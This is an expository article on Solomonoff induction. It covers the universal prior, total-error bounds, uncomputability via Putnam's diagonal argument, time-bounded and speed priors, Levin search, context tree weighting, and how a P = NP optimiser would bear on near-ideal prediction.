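# Approximating Solomonoff induction: could strong optimisation give near-ideal prediction?

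## What is Solomonoff induction, and what does it promise?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis, and gives short programs more weight than long ones at the start. Each new piece of data shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed the method from 1960 onwards as a general theory of inductive reasoning, which means reasoning from what has been observed to what has not.

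Solomonoff induction is attractive mainly because its total prediction error provably stays below a fixed limit, even over an infinite future, if the data come from a process that a computer could simulate. That limit is roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, however long it runs, so researchers treat it as an ideal to approximate or to measure real learners against.

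### Sequences, sources and log loss

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of symbols, usually bits, that arrive one at a time. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every value it could take. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that classification and curve fitting reduce to this problem. One can write the examples and their labels as a single string, add a new unlabelled example at the end, and predict what comes next.

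The source (some papers say "environment" or "task") is the process that generates the sequence. It may be deterministic, like a machine that prints the digits of π, or random, like a series of coin tosses. Either way, it gives every finite string x a probability μ(x) that the output begins with x. For the machine that prints π, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A source is computable if some program can calculate μ.

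Log loss measures how well a predictor has done by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and almost zero for a confident forecast that turns out right. If the predictor gave the symbol probability zero, the loss is infinite.

The total log loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). This is because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, and logarithms turn products into sums. Rounded up, the total loss is also the length of the code into which the predictor could compress the string, which is why researchers move freely between prediction and compression.

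Nobody can get log loss down to zero on a noisy source. A fair coin costs one bit per toss even to someone who knows that it is fair. What matters is the excess, the extra loss compared with a predictor that already knows the source. Averaged over data from the source μ, the excess of a predictor ρ is the KL divergence:

D(μ‖ρ) = the expected value, under μ, of log₂ [ μ(x) / ρ(x) ]

It is never negative, and over strings of a given length it is zero only if each string has the same probability under ρ as under μ.

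### Every program as a hypothesis

Bayes' rule is the standard way to learn from data with a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, called its prior. When data arrive, we multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. To predict, we average the hypotheses' forecasts using the current weights. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to include or what priors to give them. Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' rule to every computable source and bases each source's prior on the length of the shortest program for it.

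The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Choosing this machine, called the reference machine, is much like choosing a programming language. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random thousand-digit number with a thousand 9s in a row. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain more or less the whole number. For a source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities.

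The universal prior gives each source ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where each program ends. Kraft's inequality then ensures that the weights add up to no more than one. Rathmanner and Hutter see this prior as reconciling two maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations, because no computable source gets weight zero. It also follows Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest theory, by giving the simplest sources the most weight.

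Put together, the universal mixture gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all computable sources ν,

and it predicts that the next symbol after x will be a with probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Strictly speaking, the sum also has to take in programs that may stall partway and never print another symbol, because no procedure can list all the well-behaved programs and leave out the others. The probabilities of the possible next symbols can then add up to slightly less than one, and one can rescale them. Sterkenburg finds this extension philosophically awkward, but it makes no difference to the argument below.

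### An example with three programs

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose the only programs are "all 0", which takes 3 bits to write, "repeat 01", which takes 5, and "fair coin", which takes 2. Their starting weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4. The data are 01010101.

| Data so far | Relative weights ("all 0" : "repeat 01" : "fair coin") | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
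|---|---|---|
| none | 4 : 1 : 8 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 4 : 1 : 4 | 0.67 |
| 01 | 0 : 1 : 2 | 0.67 |
| 0101 | 0 : 2 : 1 | 0.83 |
| 010101 | 0 : 8 : 1 | 0.94 |
| 01010101 | 0 : 32 : 1 | 0.985 |

"Fair coin" begins with eight times the weight of "repeat 01" because it is three bits shorter. "All 0" drops out at the second bit, to which it assigned probability zero. "Repeat 01" keeps its whole weight because it predicts every bit with certainty, while "fair coin" loses half its weight with each bit. After eight bits, "repeat 01" has weight 1/32 and "fair coin" has weight 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1024, a ratio of 32 to 1. "Repeat 01" assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 0 and "fair coin" assigns it 1/2, so the mixture's forecast is (32 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/33 = 32.5/33, or about 0.985.

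The mixture never settles on a single program. If the next bit were a 1, it would rule out "repeat 01" and leave "fair coin" with all the weight. The real mixture would also contain other candidates, such as "repeat 01 four times, then print 1s", each with a weight that reflects the extra bits needed to write it.

### The same thing from random bits

There is a second way to arrive at these probabilities, and it makes no mention of simplicity. Feed the reference machine an endless series of fair coin tosses as if they were a program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. The chance that the tosses begin by spelling out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The answer is therefore

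M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where one counts each program only up to the last bit that it needs to produce x.

The two routes give the same figures in the small example. The tosses spell the five-bit code for "repeat 01" with probability 1/32. The code for "fair coin" can be a two-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output, so the tosses must spell those two bits and then 01010101, which has probability 1/1024. More generally, Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish the deterministic programs in the sum from samplers, which read their own code from the input and then keep reading it for random bits. Across all strings, ξ and M agree up to a constant factor.

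Coin tosses make all input strings of a given length equally likely, but simple outputs are still more probable because they have short programs, which leave more of the input free. Shortening a program by one bit doubles the number of strings of a given length that begin with it. Rathmanner and Hutter even call this a justification of Occam's razor, since it starts from indifference between programs of equal length and ends with a bias towards short descriptions.

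### Why the total error has a limit

The main guarantee follows in three short steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a survey of the links between learning theory and the study of complexity, presents them in much the same order. Suppose the data come from a computable source μ.

First, μ is itself one of the sources in the sum that defines ξ. The other terms cannot be negative, so for every string x

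ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. The mixture may assign the data x less probability than the true source μ does, but it always assigns at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the true source's probability, and this factor stays the same however long x gets.

Next, take logarithms and change the sign:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and the right side is the total log loss of a predictor that knew the source from the start, plus K(μ) bits. Since this holds for every string, it holds on average, so the expected excess log loss D(μ‖ξ) is at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. This expected excess is also a sum of non-negative terms, one per symbol, each the expected KL divergence between the two forecasts at that step. Because the sum stays finite over an endless sequence, the terms must shrink towards zero, so on average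 the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones.

In the example, a predictor that knew the source was "repeat 01" would lose nothing on 01010101. The three-program mixture loses 3.66 bits over the eight symbols, and its total loss would never exceed 3.70 bits even if the pattern continued forever. This is below the 5 bits that the general formula allows, because only three programs share the starting weight, so "repeat 01" gets 1/13 of it instead of 1/32.

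The last step turns log loss into ordinary error. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, quote the standard inequality: add up the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities of each possible next symbol, and the sum is at most ln 2, about 0.69, times the KL divergence in bits. The total expected squared error is then at most about 0.69 × K(μ). (The figure that Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives is half as large, because he counts only the error in the probability of a 1.)

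For example, suppose the shortest program for a source of bits is 1,000 bits long. The total squared error is then at most about 693. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to that total, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 are both off by 0.1. So the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about 35,000. That is a tiny fraction of a billion forecasts, but more than someone with a few thousand data points could make. In the survey's version, a source with an s-bit program takes well over s/ε² observations before most forecasts come within ε of the truth.

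### What the guarantee covers

The theorem makes only weak assumptions about the data. They need not be independent draws, and the source may change its behaviour over time as long as some program describes the changes. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are those of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The mixture's forecasts approach certainty on the even positions and one half on the odd ones, without the mixture being given this pattern in advance.

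The source does not have to be exactly computable. A coin may have a bias that no program can calculate, yet a simple program can average over all possible biases and predict the coin well. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the universal mixture's total loss exceeds that of any such computable average by no more than the average's complexity. The excess loss against the true bias then grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the excess per toss goes to zero.

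We can also drop the assumption about the source, because the second step of the proof works on every string and with any computable predictor in place of μ, even one unrelated to how the data arose. Sterkenburg presents this as the stronger reading of the result, in which the universal mixture falls behind a given computable predictor by at most a constant number of bits on any sequence. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction for newcomers, applies this to the reader. If a program could simulate you as you try to guess the next symbol, the mixture includes that program with a very small weight, so it does at most a limited amount worse than you.

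The Solomonoff mixture can still do worse than a single program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the simplest example, an endless run of zeros. A program that only ever predicts zeros has no loss on this sequence, but the mixture always has some because it must also give weight to other possibilities. The guarantee limits the difference between their losses.

For a complicated source, K(μ) may be enormous, and then the limit on total error is not very informative. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one picture for ever, where the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The limit on total error is therefore about a million, but nearly all of that error falls within the first showing. They cite a refined theorem in which the limit on future error depends on the complexity of the source given the data so far. Once the picture has appeared in full,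 that complexity is small, because a very short program can repeat the picture. K(μ) is best thought of as a rough measure of the error the mixture makes while learning what the source is. The mixture makes that error about once, and a description of the source would have taken about as many bits.

### What counts as near-ideal

Real learners can be judged by how closely they approach the universal mixture. Li and Teng measure the gap as η, the number of bits by which an approximate predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's. Prediction is near-ideal in this sense when η is small compared with the length of the data.

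In the strictest case, η is a constant. If a learner always stays within 100 bits of the mixture, then on a source with K(μ) = 1,000, its total excess over the truth never exceeds 1,100 bits, and its forecasts still converge. Suppose instead that a learner loses a hundredth of a bit more than the mixture on every symbol. That is close to the ideal per symbol and would satisfy most engineers, but the extra loss reaches 10,000 bits after a million symbols and keeps growing, so the learner lacks the ideal's guarantee of a bounded total excess.

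The choice of data to average over also matters. Li and Teng measure η on data drawn from the universal mixture, where simple sources appear far more often than complicated ones. A small gap on each source separately would be much harder to achieve.

### How much depends on the machine

K depends on the reference machine, and with it the whole prior. The dependence has a limit. Suppose that a string has a short program on machine A and we want one for machine B. We can write an interpreter for A that runs on B, put it in front of the original program, and run the two together. If the interpreter takes c bits, then

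K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

and c is the same for every x. The same argument runs in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. A change of machine alters the complexity of any string or source by at most a fixed number of bits, so it alters the weights by at most a fixed factor and adds at most that many bits to the limit on excess log loss.

Rathmanner and Hutter use the theorem to answer the suspicion that one could make any string look simple by inventing a language for it. One could build a long random string into a language as the value of a variable j, so that "print j" becomes the string's shortest program. But any interpreter for that language on an ordinary computer would have to contain the string's bits. Critics have stressed that the theorem does not guarantee a small constant, so agreement "up to a constant" may not be good enough.

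### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff first circulated the idea in a technical report in 1960 and published it in full as *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), where he proposed several versions of the prior and acknowledged that he had few rigorous results about them. Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the complexity measure is named, independently reached a similar notion in 1963–64. According to Gács and Vitányi, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the universal prior its present definition around 1970 and proved that it dominates every rival in a very broad class. Solomonoff relied on dominance for the convergence theorem he published in 1978, which is the limit on total squared error described above.

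Gács and Vitányi also describe an exchange at the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, held that every mathematical problem amounts to searching for an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues was not a problem of that form. McCarthy thought it over and replied that if you found a machine that produced the sequence so far and continued, you would surely take its next output as a reasonable guess. The two made no further progress on the question that summer.

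McCarthy's reply is fairly close to the theory that Solomonoff later built. The universal mixture uses every program that fits the data, whereas McCarthy would have used one, but longer programs get so much less weight that the shortest ones make up much of the total. So ideal prediction looks like a search for short programs that reproduce the data, and computers are good at searching and getting better. If a learner could search well enough, how close would it come to the ideal?

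## Why can no computer run it, and how far does a time limit get?

Better search could not compute the universal mixture exactly, because the mixture depends on whether programs that have run for a very long time will ever print anything more, and no computation can settle that. If a learner ignores slow programs, the calculation becomes finite but is still far too long to do by brute force.

### Why the sum never finishes

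Calculating M(x) requires finding which programs print x. One can run every program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever a program finishes printing x. Every program that prints x eventually finishes doing so, so the total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it.

The difficulty is that some programs have not yet printed enough to show whether they will print x. Some of them will print it after a million years, and others will loop for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and a similar proof applies to whether a program will ever print x. The only certain margin of error is therefore the combined weight of all the undecided programs. That weight never shrinks to zero, because the programs that loop for ever remain undecided, and for a long string it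 is usually far larger than M(x).

Forecasts are harder still to compute, because a forecast is a ratio of two such totals, and a ratio can rise or fall as its parts grow. Suppose that after a year of computing, the programs that have printed x followed by 0 have a combined weight of 6 units, and those that have printed x followed by 1 have 2 units. The forecast for 0 is 6/8, or 0.75. Then a short but slow program with a weight of 24 units prints x followed by 1, and the forecast for 0 falls to 6/32, or about 0.19. The first year's calculation contained no sign of this change, and the forecast may reverse again.

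Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how uncomputable these quantities are. M(x) is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of rising lower bounds that converge to it. The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value but may rise and fall along the way. Leike and Hutter describe such a program as an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

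An ordinary computer can approach only limit-computable quantities. Anything beyond those would require a halting oracle, an imagined device that can tell whether any given program halts. The mixture looks tidier without the programs that print a few symbols and then stall, but removing them can make it harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter show that, at least on some reference machines, no ordinary program can even converge to the resulting mixture, so approximating it would require such an oracle.

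### Putnam's diagonal argument

Perhaps some cleverer method could predict every computable sequence without running all the programs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam ruled this out in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents the argument in a short modern form. Suppose that someone offers us a computable predictor whose forecasts supposedly converge to the truth on every computable sequence. We can build a sequence that defeats it:

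1. Run the predictor with no data, and note the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1.
2. Write down a bit that has probability 1/2 or less. If both have exactly 1/2, write 0.
3. Run the predictor on everything written so far, and return to step 2.

The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and a program that prints it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines. That program loses nothing, while the predictor never gives more than probability 1/2 to the bit that comes next and so loses at least one bit on every symbol.

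For example, Laplace's rule, a very old prediction method, estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). With no data the estimate is 1/2, so our sequence begins with 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so we write 1. The counts are now equal, which returns the estimate to 1/2, and we write 0 again. The sequence is 010101…, on which Laplace's rule does worse than tossing a coin. A predictor that checked for alternation would predict this sequence well, but the same three steps would then produce a slightly more complicated sequence that it would predict badly.

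Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that M is not computable. If it were, the sequence built against it would have a program of some length s, and the guarantee would limit M's total loss on that sequence to roughly s bits. But M would lose at least one bit per symbol, so its loss would exceed that limit after about s symbols.

A variant by Sterkenburg shows that the forecasts cannot even be lower semicomputable. If they were, we could run the calculation and eventually detect any forecast for a 1 above one half. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the forecast for another 1 passes one half, writing a 0, and starting again. Each run of 1s must end, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the forecasts must converge on it. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture favours the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee.

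Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses a predictor that is right only in the limit has to decide, at every step, when to stop computing and act on the current guess. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program could make the decision, there is no procedure to follow. So any approximation we actually run will never do better than chance on some computable sequence.

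### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

A more modest aim is to predict all reasonably simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asked how complicated a predictor must be to do this. The predictor makes a definite guess at each bit. Legg's standard is generous, because the predictor can use unlimited time, memory and data, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

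To succeed on every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor must itself be at least about n bits long. This follows from Putnam's construction, which turns a predictor into a sequence that defeats it. The program for that sequence is longer than the predictor by only a fixed number of bits, c, so a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence of complexity at most 1,000 + c. A short predictor can still succeed on some very complicated sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 succeeds on any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however long and random the beginning is.

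Legg also proves that only slightly more than n bits are enough. His predictor stores a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then copies bit k + 1 from the first one whose earlier output matches the data. Once k is large enough, all the programs that stall have dropped out and only the right ones remain. Writing down h takes about n bits. Those bits in effect solve the halting problem for short programs, so no general method can calculate them.

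As n grows, these predictors soon become impossible to find by proof. A program could search all the proofs in a chosen system of axioms until it found one that some predictor succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, because it would contain only the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. If it ever found a proof, it would be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the predictors do. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, this limit takes effect when n is of the order of 1,000 bits, which is as much information as two lines of text.

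All of this depends on sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg describes another predictor that, after n bits of data, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the data. Once n is large, it succeeds on every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, however complex the sequence is. One could even replace 2^n with a much faster-growing function. So a short predictor can provably learn every sequence except those that are absurdly slow to compute. But the predictor itself is hopelessly slow. After only 100 bits of data, it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which is more than 10^60 steps for a single guess.

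### The time-bounded universal mixture

The time-bounded universal mixture does the same for probabilities. Fix a limit of t steps, and count only what programs print within it:

M_t(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p that print x within t steps.

The limit applies to the whole string, so it has to be large enough for all the data we expect to see. A machine needs at least one step to read each bit of a program, so only programs of up to t bits can contribute. The sum is therefore finite, and a computer can work it out exactly by running each program for t steps. As t grows, M_t(x) rises towards M(x).

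The guarantee still holds for every source that stays within the time limit. If a program of s bits generates the source's data and always finishes within t steps, it keeps its full weight in M_t, so the dominance argument still works and the total excess log loss is at most s bits. However, s may be larger than the source's Kolmogorov complexity, because the shortest program for the source may take more than t steps.

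With a time limit, we lose the sources that have short programs but no fast ones. For example, a short program could run the first million programs for 2^1000 steps each, printing 1 for each one that stops and 0 for each one that doesn't. The full mixture would lose at most a few hundred bits on this sequence. With any practical limit, M_t would get the easy cases right, since many programs stop at once or loop in obvious ways, but it could do little more than guess at the others.

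M_t also fails on the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it. A short program can generate that sequence by calculating M_t and writing the less likely bit, but it takes more than t steps. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, notice the same pattern in several priors, including M. Each prior succeeds on every sequence in some class of computational difficulty and therefore lies outside that class, which means that a general predictor has to do more computing than the sources it predicts.

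It may have to do far more. A source with a 100-bit program is simple, since 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text. There are 2^100 strings of that length, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, would take about 40,000 years to run each one for one step. Every ten extra bits would multiply the time by about a thousand.

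Strict enough limits make the calculation manageable. Filan and colleagues describe a mixture that Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1989. It covers sources that run in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the length of the data) and need only about log n bits of program to predict n symbols. Few programs are that short, so the mixture can also be computed in polynomial time. But log₂ n is only 20 for a million symbols, so the programs can be a few dozen bits long at most. The limits must also be chosen in advance, and the mixture leaves out any source that runs even slightly too slowly.

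### Levin search

Levin search needs no time limit set in advance. It looks for a single program that solves a problem, and works whenever a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here, the check is to run a program and compare its output with the data. Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had used a universal machine to define complexity, and Levin recalls noticing that a similar construction gives the best possible algorithm for any search problem, up to a constant factor.

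Schmidhuber (2003) describes the procedure in *The New AI*. It starts with a small total time T, runs every program for its share of T, which is 2^(−length) × T, and checks whether the program has solved the problem. If none has, it doubles T and starts again. A program that loops for ever uses up only its own share, so there is no need to know which programs halt.

A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps, including the check, gets enough time once T reaches 2^ℓ × t. Each round takes about as long as all the earlier ones together, so the whole search takes a small multiple of 2^ℓ × t steps. Adding one bit to the program therefore lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time does.

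The post *Universal Search* (2003), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, uses the idea to describe an algorithm for factoring numbers that is the fastest possible, up to a constant. The algorithm lists all programs and gives half of the computing time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, until one of them prints a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, this takes at most 2^i times as long as that program would alone. The constant 2^i does not depend on the number being factored, but it may be so large that the algorithm is useless.

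Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, calculates that to predict a source that takes about 400 bits to describe, Levin search needs on the order of 2^400 times the running time of the program it is looking for, which is more computation than the observable universe could supply. Hutter devised a method that brings the multiplying factor close to one by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But the proof search adds a fixed amount of computation that may be just as large. Schmidhuber calls both methods academic exercises that show how little an optimal rate of growth can mean in practice.

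Search time depends on the length of the part of the program that is still missing, so reusing old solutions can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a library of earlier programs supplies 60 of the 100 bits we need. Only 2^40 candidates remain, and the machine that needed 40,000 years could now run a step of each in about a microsecond. Solomonoff recommended this approach, and Özkural tested a version of it on six simple functions. With reuse, the system learned all six in 245 seconds instead of 7,150, and it found x⁴ 272 times faster by squaring twice.

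Schmidhuber reports a harder case, in which a system called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver first learned to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. This took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, the system found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, partly by reusing what it had found for the first task. Both programs are still tiny compared with ordinary software. Reuse also requires a series of easier problems leading up to the hard one, with each step short enough to find by search.

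### The Speed Prior

A fixed time limit is rather crude, because a program that takes exactly t steps keeps its full weight while one that takes a single step more gets none. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior that favours data with fast programs, because M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He assumed that all the data that take more than t steps to compute should have a combined prior probability of at most about 1/t. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the idea with a monkey at a keyboard that has to type a maximum running time before it types the program. If the program exceeds that time, there is no output.

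Filan and colleagues study both Schmidhuber's prior and a close relative of their own, in which each program has the weight

2^(−length) / (running time).

A 20-bit program might take 2^40 steps, about a trillion, to do a job that a 40-bit program does in 2^10 steps, about a thousand. In the universal prior, the shorter program has about a million times the weight of the longer one. Here their weights are instead 2^(−60) and 2^(−50), so the longer, faster program has about a thousand times the weight of the shorter one.

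The guarantee is nearly as good as M's. A program's weight now falls as the data get longer, because printing more symbols takes more steps, but it falls slowly. For example, if a 100-bit program needs n² steps to print n symbols, its weight after a million symbols is 2^(−100) divided by 10^12, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 100 + 40 = 140 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that the excess log loss grows no faster than the logarithm of n for every source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. Unlike Vovk's mixture, this prior does not require choosing the polynomial beforehand.

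Schmidhuber's original version in effect counts the length of a program twice. This does little harm for a deterministic source, where it only doubles a fixed penalty. But the random bits of a noisy source are also part of the program, so the proven limit on loss grows by an extra bit with every coin toss, which makes it useless. Filan and colleagues leave open whether the original prior predicts noisy sources well, and suspect it has no comparable guarantee.

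The known method for approximating the original version takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction to prove that no polynomial-time method exists for either. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, we could use it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence on which it errs at every step, but the prior's guarantee allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

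If a polynomial-time program generates the data, one can approximate the original Speed Prior on those data in polynomial time. But the bound in the proof contains the factor 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that program. For a 100-bit program the factor is 2^200, so the bound still includes an enormous search time as a constant factor.

The Speed Prior also implies strong claims about the world. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* applies it to the history of the universe and concludes that short futures are more likely than long ones. In Schmidhuber's later version, the chance that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), and all apparent randomness in physics comes from a fast pseudo-random generator. Anyone who doubts these predictions can still use the prior for convenience, but must justify it another way.

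### Context tree weighting

An alternative to limiting the running time of programs is to restrict the hypotheses to a class regular enough that an exact mixture takes little computation. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens introduced in 1995, does this for rules that predict the next bit from the last few bits. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) explain the method in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* and extend it to agents that act.

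Each hypothesis is a prediction suffix tree. For example, a tree might use one probability for the next bit if the last bit was 1, and choose between two others if it was 0, depending on the bit before that. If trees can use at most the last D bits, there are 5 of them for D = 2, 458,330 for D = 5, and more than 10^45 for D = 8. A tree whose shape takes g bits to write down starts with weight 2^(−g), so simpler trees start with more weight, as in the universal prior.

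The method is fast because the trees share their parts. The predictor keeps one large tree with a node for every context of up to D bits. At each node, it counts the 0s and 1s that have followed that context. From these counts, a standard formula gives the probability of those bits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Call this the node's own probability. The nodes at depth D use it unchanged, and every other node combines it with the results from the two longer contexts below:

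P(node) = ½ · (own probability) + ½ · P(first child) · P(second child).

The two halves correspond to the hypotheses that looking further back doesn't help and that it does. Multiplying out all the brackets shows that the value at the top of the tree is exactly the weighted sum over all the suffix trees. Each new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes along one path, so for D = 8, nine small updates give the same value as a sum with more than 10^45 terms.

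When D = 1, there are only two trees. One ignores the context and the other uses the last bit, and they start with equal weight. Suppose the data are 10101010, preceded by a 0 that serves as the first context. Laplace's rule fails forever on this kind of sequence. In these eight bits, a 1 has followed 0 four times and a 0 has followed 1 four times, so the tree that uses the last bit now has 70 times the weight of the other. It gives probability 0.9 to a 1 coming next, and the other tree gives 0.5, so the mixture's forecast is (70 × 0.9 + 0.5)/71, or about 0.89.

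Veness and colleagues prove a limit on the error of any such mixture, even if the true source is not in the class. For every hypothesis in the class with starting weight w, the total squared error is at most −ln w plus the KL divergence (in nats) from the source to that hypothesis. So the mixture predicts well if some fairly simple hypothesis in the class does. But nobody knows how to use the last few binary digits of π to predict the next one better than chance, and context tree weighting does about as well on them as random guessing. A short program prints the digits perfectly, but no suffix tree can express that program.

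Veness and colleagues built the method into an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. It approximates AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which plans its actions with the universal mixture as its model of the world. They replaced the universal mixture with context tree weighting, and exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures. They call it the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, and report encouraging results in a variety of settings with chance and hidden information. Shortly before, Legg had written in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that attempts to make the universal theories practical had produced "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". MC-AIXI-CTW showed that such an approximation could be useful. It kept a Bayesian mixture and the preference for simplicity, but left out almost all of the programs in the universal mixture.

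Context tree weighting can use one count at one node for an enormous number of suffix trees at once. Nobody knows how to share work this way across programs in general, because two programs that differ in a single bit may have nothing in common. Approximating M_t therefore requires finding the few short programs that carry most of the weight among exponentially many that do not. The time limit removes the halting problem, because any program that fails to print the data within t steps is excluded. Checking a candidate is easy, but finding a good one with known methods takes an enormous amount of computation. Whether finding has to be so much harder than checking is essentially the P versus NP question.

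## What could a perfect optimiser do?

A perfect optimiser would quickly solve any search problem whose solutions are quick to check. It would allow near-ideal prediction of any source that runs within a chosen time limit. It could find the shortest fast program that fits the data, and with more work it could estimate the average over all fast programs, which is a safer basis for forecasts. Nobody knows whether such an optimiser can exist, and most experts believe it cannot.

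### Finding whatever one can check

Complexity theorists count a method as efficient if it takes polynomial time. Roughly, P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient method can check. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives jigsaws, sudoku and factoring large numbers as examples of NP problems. If P = NP, we can efficiently find any solution that we can efficiently check. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

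The question goes back to 1956, when the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that searches for mathematical proofs of up to n symbols. Checking a proof is routine, but the obvious way to find one is to try every string of symbols. Gödel argued that if the machine's running time grew only in proportion to n or n², it could replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions.

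Some problems in NP are NP-complete, which means an efficient method for any one of them would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. A standard example is 3-SAT, in which the task is to set switches so that they satisfy every condition on a list. A typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on".

We can picture the perfect optimiser as an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Suppose we want the shortest program that prints a million bits of data within t steps. We first ask whether any program of at most 500,000 bits does this. The oracle can answer because a "yes" can be checked by running the program for t steps. We halve the range of possible lengths with each question, so we find the shortest length after about 20 questions. We then find the program one bit at a time,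 first asking whether any program of that length that prints the data begins with 0. If not, the first bit is 1. Finding a 100-bit program this way takes about 120 questions, instead of a search through 2^100 candidates.

### Stock prices and Shakespeare

Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, imagined using such a device to find the smallest circuits that output a table of past stock prices, the human genome or the complete works of Shakespeare. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logic gates, so a small one is automatically fast. Aaronson suggested that analysing these circuits might let us make an easy fortune on Wall Street, retrace evolution or even generate Shakespeare's 38th play. He argued that "that which we can compress we can understand", and that we can predict what we understand.

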